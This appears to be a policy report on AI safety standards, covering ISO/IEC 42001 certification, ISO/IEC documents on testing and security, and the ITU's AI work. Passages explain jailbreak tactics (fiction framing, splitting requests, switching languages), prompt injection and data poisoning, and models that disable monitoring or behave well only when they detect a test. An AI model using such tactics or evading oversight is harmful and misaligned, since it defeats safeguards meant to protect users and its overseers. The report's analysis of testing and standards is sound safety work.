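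The best source for worldwide numbers is the ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates from accredited certifiers. The 2024 edition covered 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 on quality and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 on information security.

The 2025 edition is the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, as Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announced in October. Global ACI, the association of accreditation bodies that succeeded IAF, puts the total for all standards at more than 3.28 million certificates on 31 December 2025. The three largest standards account for 2.95 million, which leaves about 330,000 for the rest. In the 2024 survey, the smaller standards had about 271,000 in total. If that total did not fall, ISO/IEC 42001 had fewer than 70,000 certificates at the end of 2025, and almost certainly far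 fewer, because the established standards have been growing. Readers can look up the current figure by standard in IAF CertSearch, the accreditation bodies' database.

### A certified company releases a dangerous model

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own, as Trout and colleagues report. Suppose that a different, hypothetical developer with a valid certificate trains a model with similar skills and sells access to it. The certificate covers the model. The company's records could look like this:

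| Clause or control | What the company records |
|---|---|
| 8.4 Impact assessment | Criminals could foreseeably use the model to break into networks |
| 8.2 Risk assessment | Severe consequences, low likelihood with a filter in place; "medium" overall, which the company's criteria allow |
| 8.3 Risk treatment | A filter on requests for attack code and identity checks on customers; a vice-president accepts the remaining risk |
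| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | The filter stopped 97% of test requests, against the company's own target of 95% |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Three weeks after release, logs show that a criminal group has got past the filter |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | The company tells the customers affected |
| 10.2 Nonconformity and corrective action | The company finds the cause, retrains the filter and tests it again |

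By now the group has broken into a hospital. At the next surveillance visit, the auditors find from the records that the company assessed the hazard before release, stayed within its own criteria, noticed the incident and corrected the fault. They report no nonconformity, so the certificate remains valid.

The weak point was the company's 95% target, which was far too low for this hazard. If each request has an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who sends 100 of them has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But the company was free to set that target. An auditor who knew the field might question it, and clause 6 does require criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It would still be hard to fail the company, because the standard contains no figure to compare the target with.

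An auditor could record a major nonconformity if the company had released the model without an assessment, or had claimed in its statement of applicability to monitor the model but kept no logs. If the company then failed to fix the problem, the certifier could suspend or withdraw the certificate. If the filter had stopped only 60% of requests, the company would have missed its own target, and an auditor could fail it for releasing the model anyway.

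But the company could correct most of these failures without changing the model. It could carry out the missing assessment, find out why nobody had done it and train the staff responsible. It would also keep its certificate, whatever the model did, if it had left the model out of the scope of its management system.

### Is certification only paperwork?

Critics can point to that example and argue that certification measures paperwork. The company sets its own limits, pays the auditor who checks whether it has kept them, and can switch to another auditor. BSI, a British certifier, described the AI certification field as "becoming crowded" when it announced accreditation from both the British and the Dutch accreditation bodies in November 2025. Accreditation limits how far certifiers can compete by being lenient, but it can't remove their incentive to do so.

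Companies make the problem worse when they claim more in their announcements than an audit can establish. Manfra wrote that certification gives customers further assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations", but the auditors examined the management system, not the services. Anthropic claimed independent validation that it had a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", which is closer to what the auditors checked.

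Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have reason to check more than the certificate. Trout and colleagues advise them to ask about a company's governance practices and also to conduct or require performance evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also call for prescriptive standards for AI agents and programmes to accredit auditors, suggesting that a well-run management system is not enough.

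Defenders of certification reply that documented processes make later technical rules enforceable. Suppose a law adopts the limit from the network test described earlier, of no more than 10 successes in 1,000 attempts. To enforce it, a regulator has to know which version of the model the company released, with which safeguards, who tested it and what the results were. A developer that kept no records could dispute all of these facts. A certified developer should already have the records, someone responsible for the release and an auditor who knows where to find them. It would also add the new limit to its risk criteria, because its management system has to take account of the legal requirements that apply to the company.

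Medical devices already work roughly this way. Manufacturers certify their management systems to ISO 13485 and separately show that each device meets technical standards, such as those for electrical safety. The management system helps ensure that the devices they go on to produce match the one the laboratory tested. The 2024 survey counted 31,215 ISO 13485 certificates.

The reply is good, but it depends on technical rules that mostly don't exist yet for frontier models. Until they do, an auditor can enforce only the company's own criteria. The records are still useful in the meantime, because a company that has accepted a serious risk in a signed, dated record will find it harder to tell a court later that nobody had foreseen the harm. The manager who has to sign may also hesitate to accept the risk.

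ISO/IEC 42001 has a limited legal role in Europe. It has been adopted as European standard EN ISO/IEC 42001, and the Estonian standards body EVS has published it as a national standard. For the EU's AI Act, however, the European standards bodies are writing a separate quality management standard, and its draft completed its public enquiry in January 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

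ISO/IEC 42001 satisfies the broad reading of a safety standard for AI developers. ISO and the IEC have published it, and it contains requirements that developers can fail, that cover harm to people and society, and that an outsider can check. It does not satisfy the middle reading, because the same clauses and controls apply to a bank's credit-scoring model and a frontier language model, and none were written for generative or general-purpose models. It does not satisfy the strict reading either, because a frontier developer can conform without meeting any specific requirement on cyberattack, biological misuse or loss of control.

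## ISO and IEC documents on AI risk, testing and security

ISO/IEC 42001 lets developers choose their own tests and limits. ISO and the IEC have published or are drafting more than a dozen other documents on AI risk, testing and security, and some could narrow that choice. But most contain only guidance or information, and the two that deal with probing a chatbot for dangerous behaviour are still in early drafting.

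ISO gives every project a stage code. Stage 20 is preparation in a working group, 30 is the committee draft, 40 is the vote on a Draft International Standard, 50 is final approval and 60 is publication. The digits after the point show the project's progress within the stage. The table gives each draft's latest recorded stage and its month.

| Document | Subject | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
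| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | Guidance | Published February 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Transparency | Taxonomy | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety | Information | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | Functional safety | Requirements, guidance and examples, in that order | Committee drafts, 30.60 (June 2026) |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness, overview | Information | Published March 2021 |
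| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness, formal methods | Methodology | Published August 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness, statistical methods | Methodology | Draft, vote closed, 40.60 (June 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security of AI systems | Guidance | Published October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Testing, overview | Requirements and guidance | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Guidance | Second final draft (August 2026) |
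| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Guidance | In preparation (August 2026) |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing of generative text systems | Requirements and guidance | In preparation, 20.00 (June 2026) |

### Risk management and transparency

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. It advises developers on how to identify, rate and treat risks, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and on how to monitor them after release. The annexes list objectives and sources of risk specific to AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 marked the project as "horizontal" in April 2022, meaning that its subject concerns many committees and industries.

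Like ISO/IEC 42001, the guidance sets no level of risk above which a company must not release a model.

ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), is a published International Standard that lists and defines the kinds of information people may need about an AI system. Developers, customers and regulators who use it should all understand the same thing by an entry on, say, a model's training data. The taxonomy is useful groundwork for a law that requires disclosure, but it doesn't itself oblige developers to disclose anything. SC 42 agreed to put the project to a ballot in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the standard wasn't published until November 2025.

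### Functional safety

Functional safety, which keeps faulty equipment from injuring people, is the engineering discipline closest to what most people mean by a safety standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the Technical Report numbered 5469, distinguishes three ways in which AI can be involved:

- AI performs the safety function itself, as when a neural network stops a robot arm because a person has come too close.
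- Conventional equipment guards a machine that AI controls, for example by cutting the power if the arm moves too fast.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function that may contain no AI at all.

The report sets no requirements, so SC 42 and the IEC's functional safety subcommittee are writing a Technical Specification that does. Part 1 of the TS 22440 series sets requirements for the same three uses, part 2 gives guidance and part 3 works through examples. Engineers are meant to use the specification with the existing functional safety standards for their equipment. ISO/IEC describe it as a guide for professionals who develop safety-related systems. It also covers how security threats can affect safety. SC 42 agreed to launch the ballot on the requirements in April 2023. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and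 AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026.

These requirements will matter a great deal to a company that makes industrial robots, but they will probably affect a frontier developer only indirectly. If engineers use the developer's model to write the code for an emergency stop, the requirements apply to the engineers' work, and a customer may ask the developer about them.

### Robustness

A neural network is robust if it keeps performing well when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The 24029 series covers how to assess robustness. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a 31-page survey of the available statistical, formal and empirical methods.

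Formal methods try to prove mathematically that a network has some property. The second part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) covers how to select and apply them, and allows for three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. For example, an engineer could try to prove that a network that recognises road signs will detect the stop sign in every image that differs from a given photograph by less than 2% in each pixel. If the proof succeeds, it covers all such images, including those nobody tested.

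This is hard to apply to a large language model. "Less than 2% in each pixel" defines an exact set of inputs, but nobody has a comparable definition of "every way of asking for help with a nerve agent". The networks are also so large that proofs take a lot of computation, even for properties that someone can define.

Statistical methods estimate how often a network fails instead of proving that it can't, so they fit language models better. ISO members finished voting on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* on 28 April 2026. The 16-page draft covers how to select, apply and manage these methods. A committee could build on this methodology when writing a test for a particular hazard.

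### Security

The newest of the published documents is ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, which came out on 14 October 2026 after about four years of work. It comes from SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security, rather than from SC 42. It is meant to inform organisations that develop or use AI about threats specific to AI systems and how to detect and reduce them.

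The document covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page of advice on each, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by the consultancy IsecT. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false material in the training data. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read, such as a web page. Other attackers try to recover the training data from a finished model or steal the model itself.

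All of these are attacks on an AI system. ISO27001security points out that the document covers threats to the system's owner, not the use of AI to attack others. The document also largely leaves out accidents and insider threats. A frontier developer can therefore use it to protect a model from thieves, but would need other guidance on threats from its own staff and on customers who want help hacking a hospital's computers.

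### The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing

The series on testing AI comes closest to supplying what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. SC 42 develops the series in a joint working group with SC 7, the subcommittee on software engineering. In June 2026 the catalogue listed parts 2, 3, 7 and 8.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), the only published part, applies the general software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. A developer starts by identifying the risks of its system and uses them to decide what to test and how. The document describes tests of the data and the model, and measures of how much a set of tests covers. An annex contains a worked example of a risk assessment. The requirements for test processes and test records come from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119.

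An auditor could check those records, so part 2 counts as a safety standard for AI developers under the broad reading. It doesn't meet the middle reading because it applies to all types of AI, not specifically to generative or general-purpose models.

Part 3 gives guidance on using formal methods, simulation and evaluation for verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. SC 42 agreed to launch the project in April 2022. In October 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) referred the final draft back to the committee. A second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026, and ISO/IEC (2026) were still selling it as a draft in August.

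ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is about red teaming. It covers how to set objectives, identify ways to attack a system, plan and run the exercise, report the findings and fit the work into the system's life cycle. It will apply to all types of AI and contain only guidance. The project dates from 15 April 2025, and in late August 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as an approved work item, with no committee draft.

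### Singapore's proposal for generative AI

Part 8 is the project closest to a safety standard for chatbot developers. SC 42 discussed it at its 17th plenary, held in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026, where the hosts expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, and EnterpriseSG, its enterprise agency, announced in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) that Singapore had proposed the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI.

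The announcement slightly overstates the project. The document will be a Technical Specification, not an International Standard, and ISO/IEC had begun work on it on 12 September 2025, so the project was not new in April. In June 2026 it was still at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, although a working group had prepared a draft. The draft has yet to go through the committee and a ballot of the P-members.

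Singapore wants to standardise two methods, benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, the tester gives the model a prepared set of tasks and scores the answers against criteria fixed in advance. A benchmark for harmful answers might contain 300 requests that a model ought to refuse, and the score would be the share it answers. Another tester can run the same benchmark on another model and compare the results. But a benchmark covers only the attacks its makers thought of, and a developer that has seen the requests can train its model to refuse exactly those.

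Red teamers work without a fixed list of tests. A tester who asks for a working computer virus and is refused might recast the request as a scene in a novel, split it into innocent-looking steps or switch to another language, and then pursue whatever seems to be working. Other AI models can do this as well as people. Red teaming finds weaknesses that nobody had listed, but the number found is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will run into them, because it depends so much on the testers' skill and time.

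The two methods work best together. If a red team finds that requests written as fiction get past the safeguards, the developer can add a hundred such requests to its benchmark and measure whether the next version is better.

ISO/IEC's proposed *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers systems that take text and return text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. It would set requirements and guidance for assessing their quality, including safety, and cover how to analyse, interpret and document the results. It would also describe the strengths and limits of each assessment approach. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and excludes data poisoning and attempts to extract the training data, which it treats as part of wider cybersecurity testing.

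The case for the project is that testing methods have little consistency, although developers publish red-teaming results with new models and government AI safety institutes have run joint tests. ISO/IEC note that model developers are increasingly asking for a common approach. Singapore also had material to contribute, because IMDA had already built a testing toolkit, AI Verify, and a starter kit for testing language-model applications.

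The proposal describes part 8 as building on "existing standards" such as part 7 and ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems, but neither had been published when ISO listed them in June 2026. A companion document with guidance on the risks of generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568, was a committee draft at that time.

If SC 42 publishes part 8 with its requirements intact, the specification will satisfy the middle reading. It is less clear how much it would constrain a developer, because the plan is for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that names the concerns a tester must address, and it expressly excludes figures such as a minimum number of prompts.

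### What a test standard has to fix

If a laboratory gives a model 300 adversarial prompts, once each, and the model produces a harmful answer to three of them, the measured failure rate is 1%. This rate depends on several choices that a standard could specify or leave to the laboratory.

*Sample size.* With only three failures, chance could noticeably affect the measured failure rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The table's intervals use the exact binomial method, which assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one large pool.

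| Prompts | Failures | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 1% | 0.9% to 1.1% |

With 300 prompts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the measured rate to nearly three times as high. Two laboratories that follow the same procedure can therefore get different results. If the true rate is exactly 1%, about one laboratory in 12 that draws 300 prompts will see six or more failures and report a rate of at least 2%, while a few will see none and report 0%.

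If a standard allowed a failure rate of at most 2%, the model with three failures in 300 would pass on its measured rate of 1%, but the upper end of the interval is 2.9%. The drafters would have to decide which of the two figures must stay below the limit. If they chose the upper end, the laboratory could pass the same model only by running more prompts. With 30 failures in 3,000, the measured rate would still be 1%, but the upper end would fall to 1.4%.

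*Prompt choice.* If 270 of the 300 prompts were blunt requests, which the model always refuses, and 30 were jailbreaks, then all three failures came from the jailbreaks, and the model failed on 10% of them. A second laboratory that uses 150 blunt requests and 150 jailbreaks of the same quality should expect 15 failures, or 5% of its prompts. The results differ because the laboratories tested different mixtures of prompts, not because either made a mistake. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this difference, because it allows only for chance within one mixture.

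The prompts also need to differ in more than wording. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each reworded ten times, the model may well respond the same way to all ten versions of a request. The test then provides much less information than 300 independent prompts would, and the true interval is wider than the one in the table.

*Number of attempts.* Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a prompt that fails to get a harmful answer now may get one on the next try. An attacker can keep trying. Suppose each jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on every attempt, independently. The chance that it works at least once in ten attempts is 1 minus 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 65%. The same model then produces these results, counting a prompt as a failure if any attempt succeeds:

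| Prompts | Attempts at each | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 blunt, 30 jailbreaks | 1 | 3 | 1% |
| 150 blunt, 150 jailbreaks | 1 | 15 | 5% |
| 270 blunt, 30 jailbreaks | 10 | about 20 | 6.5% |
| 150 blunt, 150 jailbreaks | 10 | about 98 | 33% |

The original result can't show whether more of the jailbreaks would work on repeated attempts. If three of the 30 always work and the other 27 never do, a single round also yields three failures, and further rounds add no new ones. The laboratory has to repeat the prompts to find out whether its model behaves this way.

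Someone must also decide what counts as a harmful answer. Laboratories often use another AI model to grade the answers. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of the harmless answers as harmful, it adds about three false failures to the three real ones, doubling the reported failure rate. The laboratory also has to state which version of the model it tested and which filters were switched on.

So a company and a critic could report failure rates of 1% and 33% for the same model, and both could be right. To make their results comparable, a standard would have to specify the mix of prompts or how to sample them, the number of attempts, what counts as a failure and how to check the grader. It would also have to require an uncertainty interval with each rate.

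Under the plan for part 8, both laboratories could probably conform and still report different results. Leaving the figures out is reasonable, because a medical chatbot and a code generator need different prompts, and any fixed list would soon be out of date or turn up in training data. Good documentation rules would at least let a reader see why 1% and 33% are both possible. But a regulator couldn't write "no more than 1% under ISO/IEC TS 42119-8" into a rule, because that wouldn't specify a single test.

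### The documents against the severe risks

Frontier developers test their most capable models for a few severe risks, but ISO and IEC have published no test method for any of these risks.

| Risk | Nearest ISO or IEC document | Standard test method |
|---|---|---|
| Users get round the safeguards | TS 42119-7 and TS 42119-8 | None published; two in preparation |
| The model helps with a cyberattack | TS 42119-8, in general terms | None |
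| The model helps to make a biological or chemical weapon | TS 42119-8, in general terms | None |
| The model acts outside human control | TS 8200 and ISO/IEC 42105 | None |
| The model speeds up AI research beyond what people can oversee | None | None |
| Someone steals the model | ISO/IEC 27090 | None; guidance on protection |

The published methods are for proving the robustness of a neural network and for organising and recording software tests. Both are useful, but a model could do well on them and still be able to plan an attack.

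ISO and the IEC have come closest on resistance to jailbreaks, which is only part of the problem. A jailbreak test measures how often a model gives a forbidden answer, while a test for biological misuse has to establish whether the answer would help. One way to do that is to have two groups plan the same task, one with the model and one with only the internet, and have specialists judge the plans. Cyberattack ability is easier to score, as with the test networks described earlier. The proposal for part 8 does not specifically cover tests for biological misuse or cyberattack. It names the risks of false statements, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data, though it also mentions probing for potential misuse.

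Two ISO/IEC documents deal with loss of control, but they cover less of it than their titles suggest. ISO/IEC TS 8200, already published, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how control passes between a system and its operator. ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight, was at the final approval stage in June 2026. Both are based on the assumption that the system will not interfere with its controls. Neither gives a way to measure whether a model would disable its monitoring or behave well only when it detects that it is being tested, which frontier developers also want to know.

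Such tests usually involve agents, which use tools and take actions, but part 8 covers only text input and output. In October 2026, Singapore's government launched a starter kit that checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026). Singapore also introduced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI the same day (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). IMDA's earlier kit contributed to part 8, so this one may become the basis of another proposal to SC 42.

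Even government testers haven't settled how to evaluate agents. The international network of AI institutes, whose members include Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members were still raising open questions about agents at the meeting in Seoul that month.

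## What the ITU has produced on AI

In March 2026, the ITU had over 470 AI standards and related publications "in development or published", according to the secretary-general's report to its governing council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Most of the work in that report is about using AI in areas the ITU already covered, such as phone networks, video and smart cities. One Recommendation deals directly with general-purpose models, and it is about benchmarking.

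The figure of 470 includes drafts and publications other than standards, so it is not a count of standards in force. The council report gives a separate figure for only one of the ITU-T's study groups: SG21, which covers multimedia, has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. The groups divide the work like this:

| Study group | Field | Examples of AI work |
|---|---|---|
| SG2 | Network operation | Toolkits for running networks with AI |
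| SG5 | Environment | Assessing the environmental impact of AI systems |
| SG11 | Signalling and testing | Measures for monitoring machine learning |
| SG12 | Quality of service | Predicting service quality with machine learning |
| SG13 | Future networks | Load balancing, collaboration between AI agents, benchmarks for generative AI in telecoms |
| SG17 | Security | Threats to AI agents, trust frameworks, agents' identities |
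| SG20 | Smart cities | AI for city services |
| SG21 | Multimedia | Image compression with neural networks, "embodied" AI such as robots |

The people who would apply most of these documents work for network operators, equipment makers and city governments. ISO and the IEC count damage to the environment as harm, so by their definition SG5's standard for assessing AI's environmental impact is about harm from AI, although few people would call it an AI safety standard.

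SG17's work is the most relevant to companies that build AI agents. If an agent books a flight for someone, the airline needs to know whose agent it is and what it may spend. A standard on agents' identities could require the developer to build in a way to prove both. Such a standard would help people trace an agent that caused damage, but it wouldn't limit what the agent can do. In March 2026 the ITU still described these standards as "emerging".

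### Three Recommendations and whom they bind

Recommendation Y.3172, on machine learning in 5G and later networks, is typical of the networking documents. It divides the machine learning process into a chain of functions that collect data from the network, prepare the data, analyse them with a model, apply the operator's policy to the result and pass it to the equipment that acts on it. The Recommendation also provides for a "sandbox", an isolated environment where an operator can train and test a model before connecting it to the live network.

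The sandbox resembles the testing that many people want before the release of a frontier model, but the operator does the testing, mainly to check that the model won't disrupt the network. A company that sells a model to the operator may have to make it fit the chain, but it doesn't have to show anything about what else the model can do.

The second example, JPEG AI, is a joint text with ISO and the IEC on compressing images with neural networks. Its requirements apply to people who write the software that encodes and decodes the images, and are precise enough that an outsider can give a decoder a test file and check the resulting image. The three organisations can evidently agree on exact, testable rules for a neural network when the task is narrow and everyone gains from doing it the same way, but a limit on dangerous capabilities meets neither condition.

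Recommendation F.748.44, adopted in March 2025, covers the benchmarking of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that its backers describe it as the first international standard for benchmarking these models. The ITU approved it six months before SC 42 registered its project on testing generative text systems, which Singapore has also presented as a first.

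This makes F.748.44 the ITU's best candidate for the middle reading of a safety standard, because it deals with general-purpose models. It is about safety only if testers use it to measure safety, since a benchmark can also score a model's translation or arithmetic. Stokel-Walker mentions no pass mark and no particular hazard. Without a pass mark, a developer could follow the Recommendation even if its model scored badly, so it falls well short of the strict reading.

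The Recommendation may still become influential, because its backers are building shared testing infrastructure on it. They launched an international initiative to do so at the ITU's summit in Geneva in July 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads the effort. If laboratories in many countries adopt the infrastructure, its designers will strongly influence what counts as a good model, whatever the Recommendation requires.

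### Focus groups and deepfakes

Much of the ITU's AI work takes place in focus groups, before standardisation begins. These groups study new subjects and write reports, and people from outside the ITU's membership can join them. A report leads to a Recommendation only if a study group takes it up and puts a text through one of the ITU-T's two approval routes.

The best-known example is the focus group on AI for health, which the ITU ran with the World Health Organization from 2018 to 2023. It looked at how to evaluate medical AI, such as software that detects disease in a scan. A Global Initiative on AI for Health has since taken over and aims to promote standardised guidelines. Another focus group deals with "AI-native" networks, which engineers design around AI from the start.

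Two more groups started in July 2026, one on embodied AI and one on verifying the identity of AI agents. Backers of the agent group include Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments. The embodied AI group's leaders are Chinese. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs SG17 and works for the American chipmaker Broadcom, complained at the Geneva summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while China has planned and organised its participation.

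The ITU works with ISO and the IEC on deepfakes through a collaboration on AI and multimedia authenticity, announced in 2024. The collaboration published its first two papers around the July 2025 summit. According to the ITU, one maps existing standards and the gaps between them, and the other advises policymakers and regulators. Neither is a standard that the maker of an image generator could follow.

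### The coordinating role

AI standards are hard to find because so many bodies write about AI. In July 2025 the ITU, ISO and the IEC launched the AI Standards Exchange Database with IEEE, the engineers' association, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Users can search it by keyword and filter by industry. It held over 700 standards and technical reports at launch, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), and over 800 by March 2026.

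The database helps developers find out what exists. It covers documents under development as well as those in force, so these totals, like the ITU's own, are a poor guide to how many requirements apply to anyone. The participating organisations share a steering committee, but each still decides what to write. At the launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that the number of standards, some of which might overlap, often confused governments and companies. He also said that the typical development cycle was "not fit for purpose for what AI needs".

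The database is one product of AI for Good, a programme of summits, competitions and training that the ITU has run since 2017 with more than 50 UN partners. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports that the July 2026 summit and a companion forum drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries. The programme regularly includes work on standards. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* lists 13 workshops at the 2025 summit, two of them on testing AI for trustworthiness. The workshops can produce proposals, but the summit cannot approve standards.

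The AI for Good Global Commission started in July 2026 with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its job is to widen access to AI and build trust, but it can't make rules. The governments of the United States and China are not members.

### The mandate before Doha

The ITU's members set its overall priorities at a Plenipotentiary Conference every four years. At the 2022 conference in Bucharest, they passed their first resolution devoted to AI, Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (ITU, 2022). In it, they told the ITU, "within its mandate and core competencies", to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and information technology, including AI that makes them more efficient, and to foster networks on which others can deploy AI.

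The resolution does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It notes that other organisations, including the joint committee of ISO and the IEC, are already writing AI standards. A study group could easily justify writing rules under the resolution for an AI system that manages a mobile network, but it would find it much harder to justify a rule on what a developer must show before releasing a model that could help make a biological weapon. The boundary seems somewhat flexible, because the ITU approved the benchmarking Recommendation, which covers foundation models in general, while this resolution was in force.

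### What the Doha conference decided

The next Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Members submitted six proposals to amend Resolution 214, according to Anthony Rutkowski's CircleID opinion post *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. He calls five of them modest: those from the African states, the Arab states, Australia and the European postal and telecommunications conference CEPT, and a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam.

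The sixth proposal, from the United States, was far-reaching. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the resolution, removed references to shared concerns, and barred the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The ITU posted it on 25 October as an addendum to the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). The new name came from President Trump, who announced it at the UN in September while rejecting international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). The US government had helped to create the resolution four years earlier. Canada and the United States' draft *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) was one of the texts that led to it.

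The outcome was milder than the American proposal. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, lists the agreed priorities, and the one on AI has three parts:

- promoting the secure and interoperable use of AI
- supporting international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient information and communication technologies
- helping developing countries build the skills and capacity to benefit from AI

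The priority refers to "AI", so the published summary does not use the new name. It is less clear what happened to the proposed ban on governance work. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, its formal decisions. But CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, published the day after the conference closed, reported that only authorised ITU users could open the provisional text. Any new wording of Resolution 214 will matter more than the summary, because a delegate who wants to stop a project will quote the resolution.

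As worded, the priority allows more work on security than the 2022 resolution spelled out, and it explicitly mentions standards, though these are still for communication technologies. "Secure use" would cover protecting an operator's AI agent from prompt injection, or making agents from different companies identify themselves to each other. It would cover training a frontier model only if interpreted generously, and none of the priority's three parts mentions severe risks or tests before release.

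### Should a UN agency set rules for AI?

The argument over AI continues an older one about the internet. Before the ITU's Doha meeting, African countries also proposed changes to the review of the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border services. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* says the underlying question is how far the ITU's responsibilities should extend, given that other organisations coordinate much of the internet.

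Governments that want a larger role for the ITU can point out that almost every country is a member and can take part. Many of these countries have neither a company that trains large models nor a national body with the staff to follow SC 42. The president of ISO said in July 2025 that about a third of SC 42's members come from developing countries. The ITU also publishes its Recommendations for free, while ISO and the IEC sell most of their standards. Governments approve ITU decisions themselves, which may make it easier for them to put those decisions into national law.

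Some countries and regional bodies have pressed the ITU to do more on AI. The African Telecommunication Union's *Proposed modifications to Resolution 69* (2024) asked it to address discriminatory access to technologies such as AI. Egypt led the adoption of an AI resolution at the ITU's 2025 development conference, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. The resolution provides for technical assistance and training, mainly for developing countries. The proposal closest to AI safety is the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, a draft resolution on ensuring that AI is safe and trustworthy. It covers only AI "in telecommunications/ICTs". The lead contact for the draft was at China Telecom, and others from India, Malaysia and Iran assisted.

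The opponents want different things. The US government rejects any international control of AI. The European Union regulates AI heavily at home but wants the ITU to keep to its mandate and avoid duplicating other bodies' work. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) supports the ITU's work on AI for sustainable development, such as the AI for Good summits. In 2022, USCIB, which represents American businesses, opposed any change to the ITU's resolution on networks that use the Internet Protocol because it considered the existing text broad and flexible enough.

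Internet organisations object mainly to how the ITU makes decisions. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) defends a model in which engineers, companies, academics and civil society contribute alongside governments, and opposes expanding the ITU's mandate into areas that bodies run this way already manage. The worry is reasonable for AI, because the people who know how to test a frontier model mostly work for companies, universities and specialised institutes, and governments have the last word in the ITU. But the alternatives have a similar weakness, because countries without such experts have little influence in bodies that rely on expertise.

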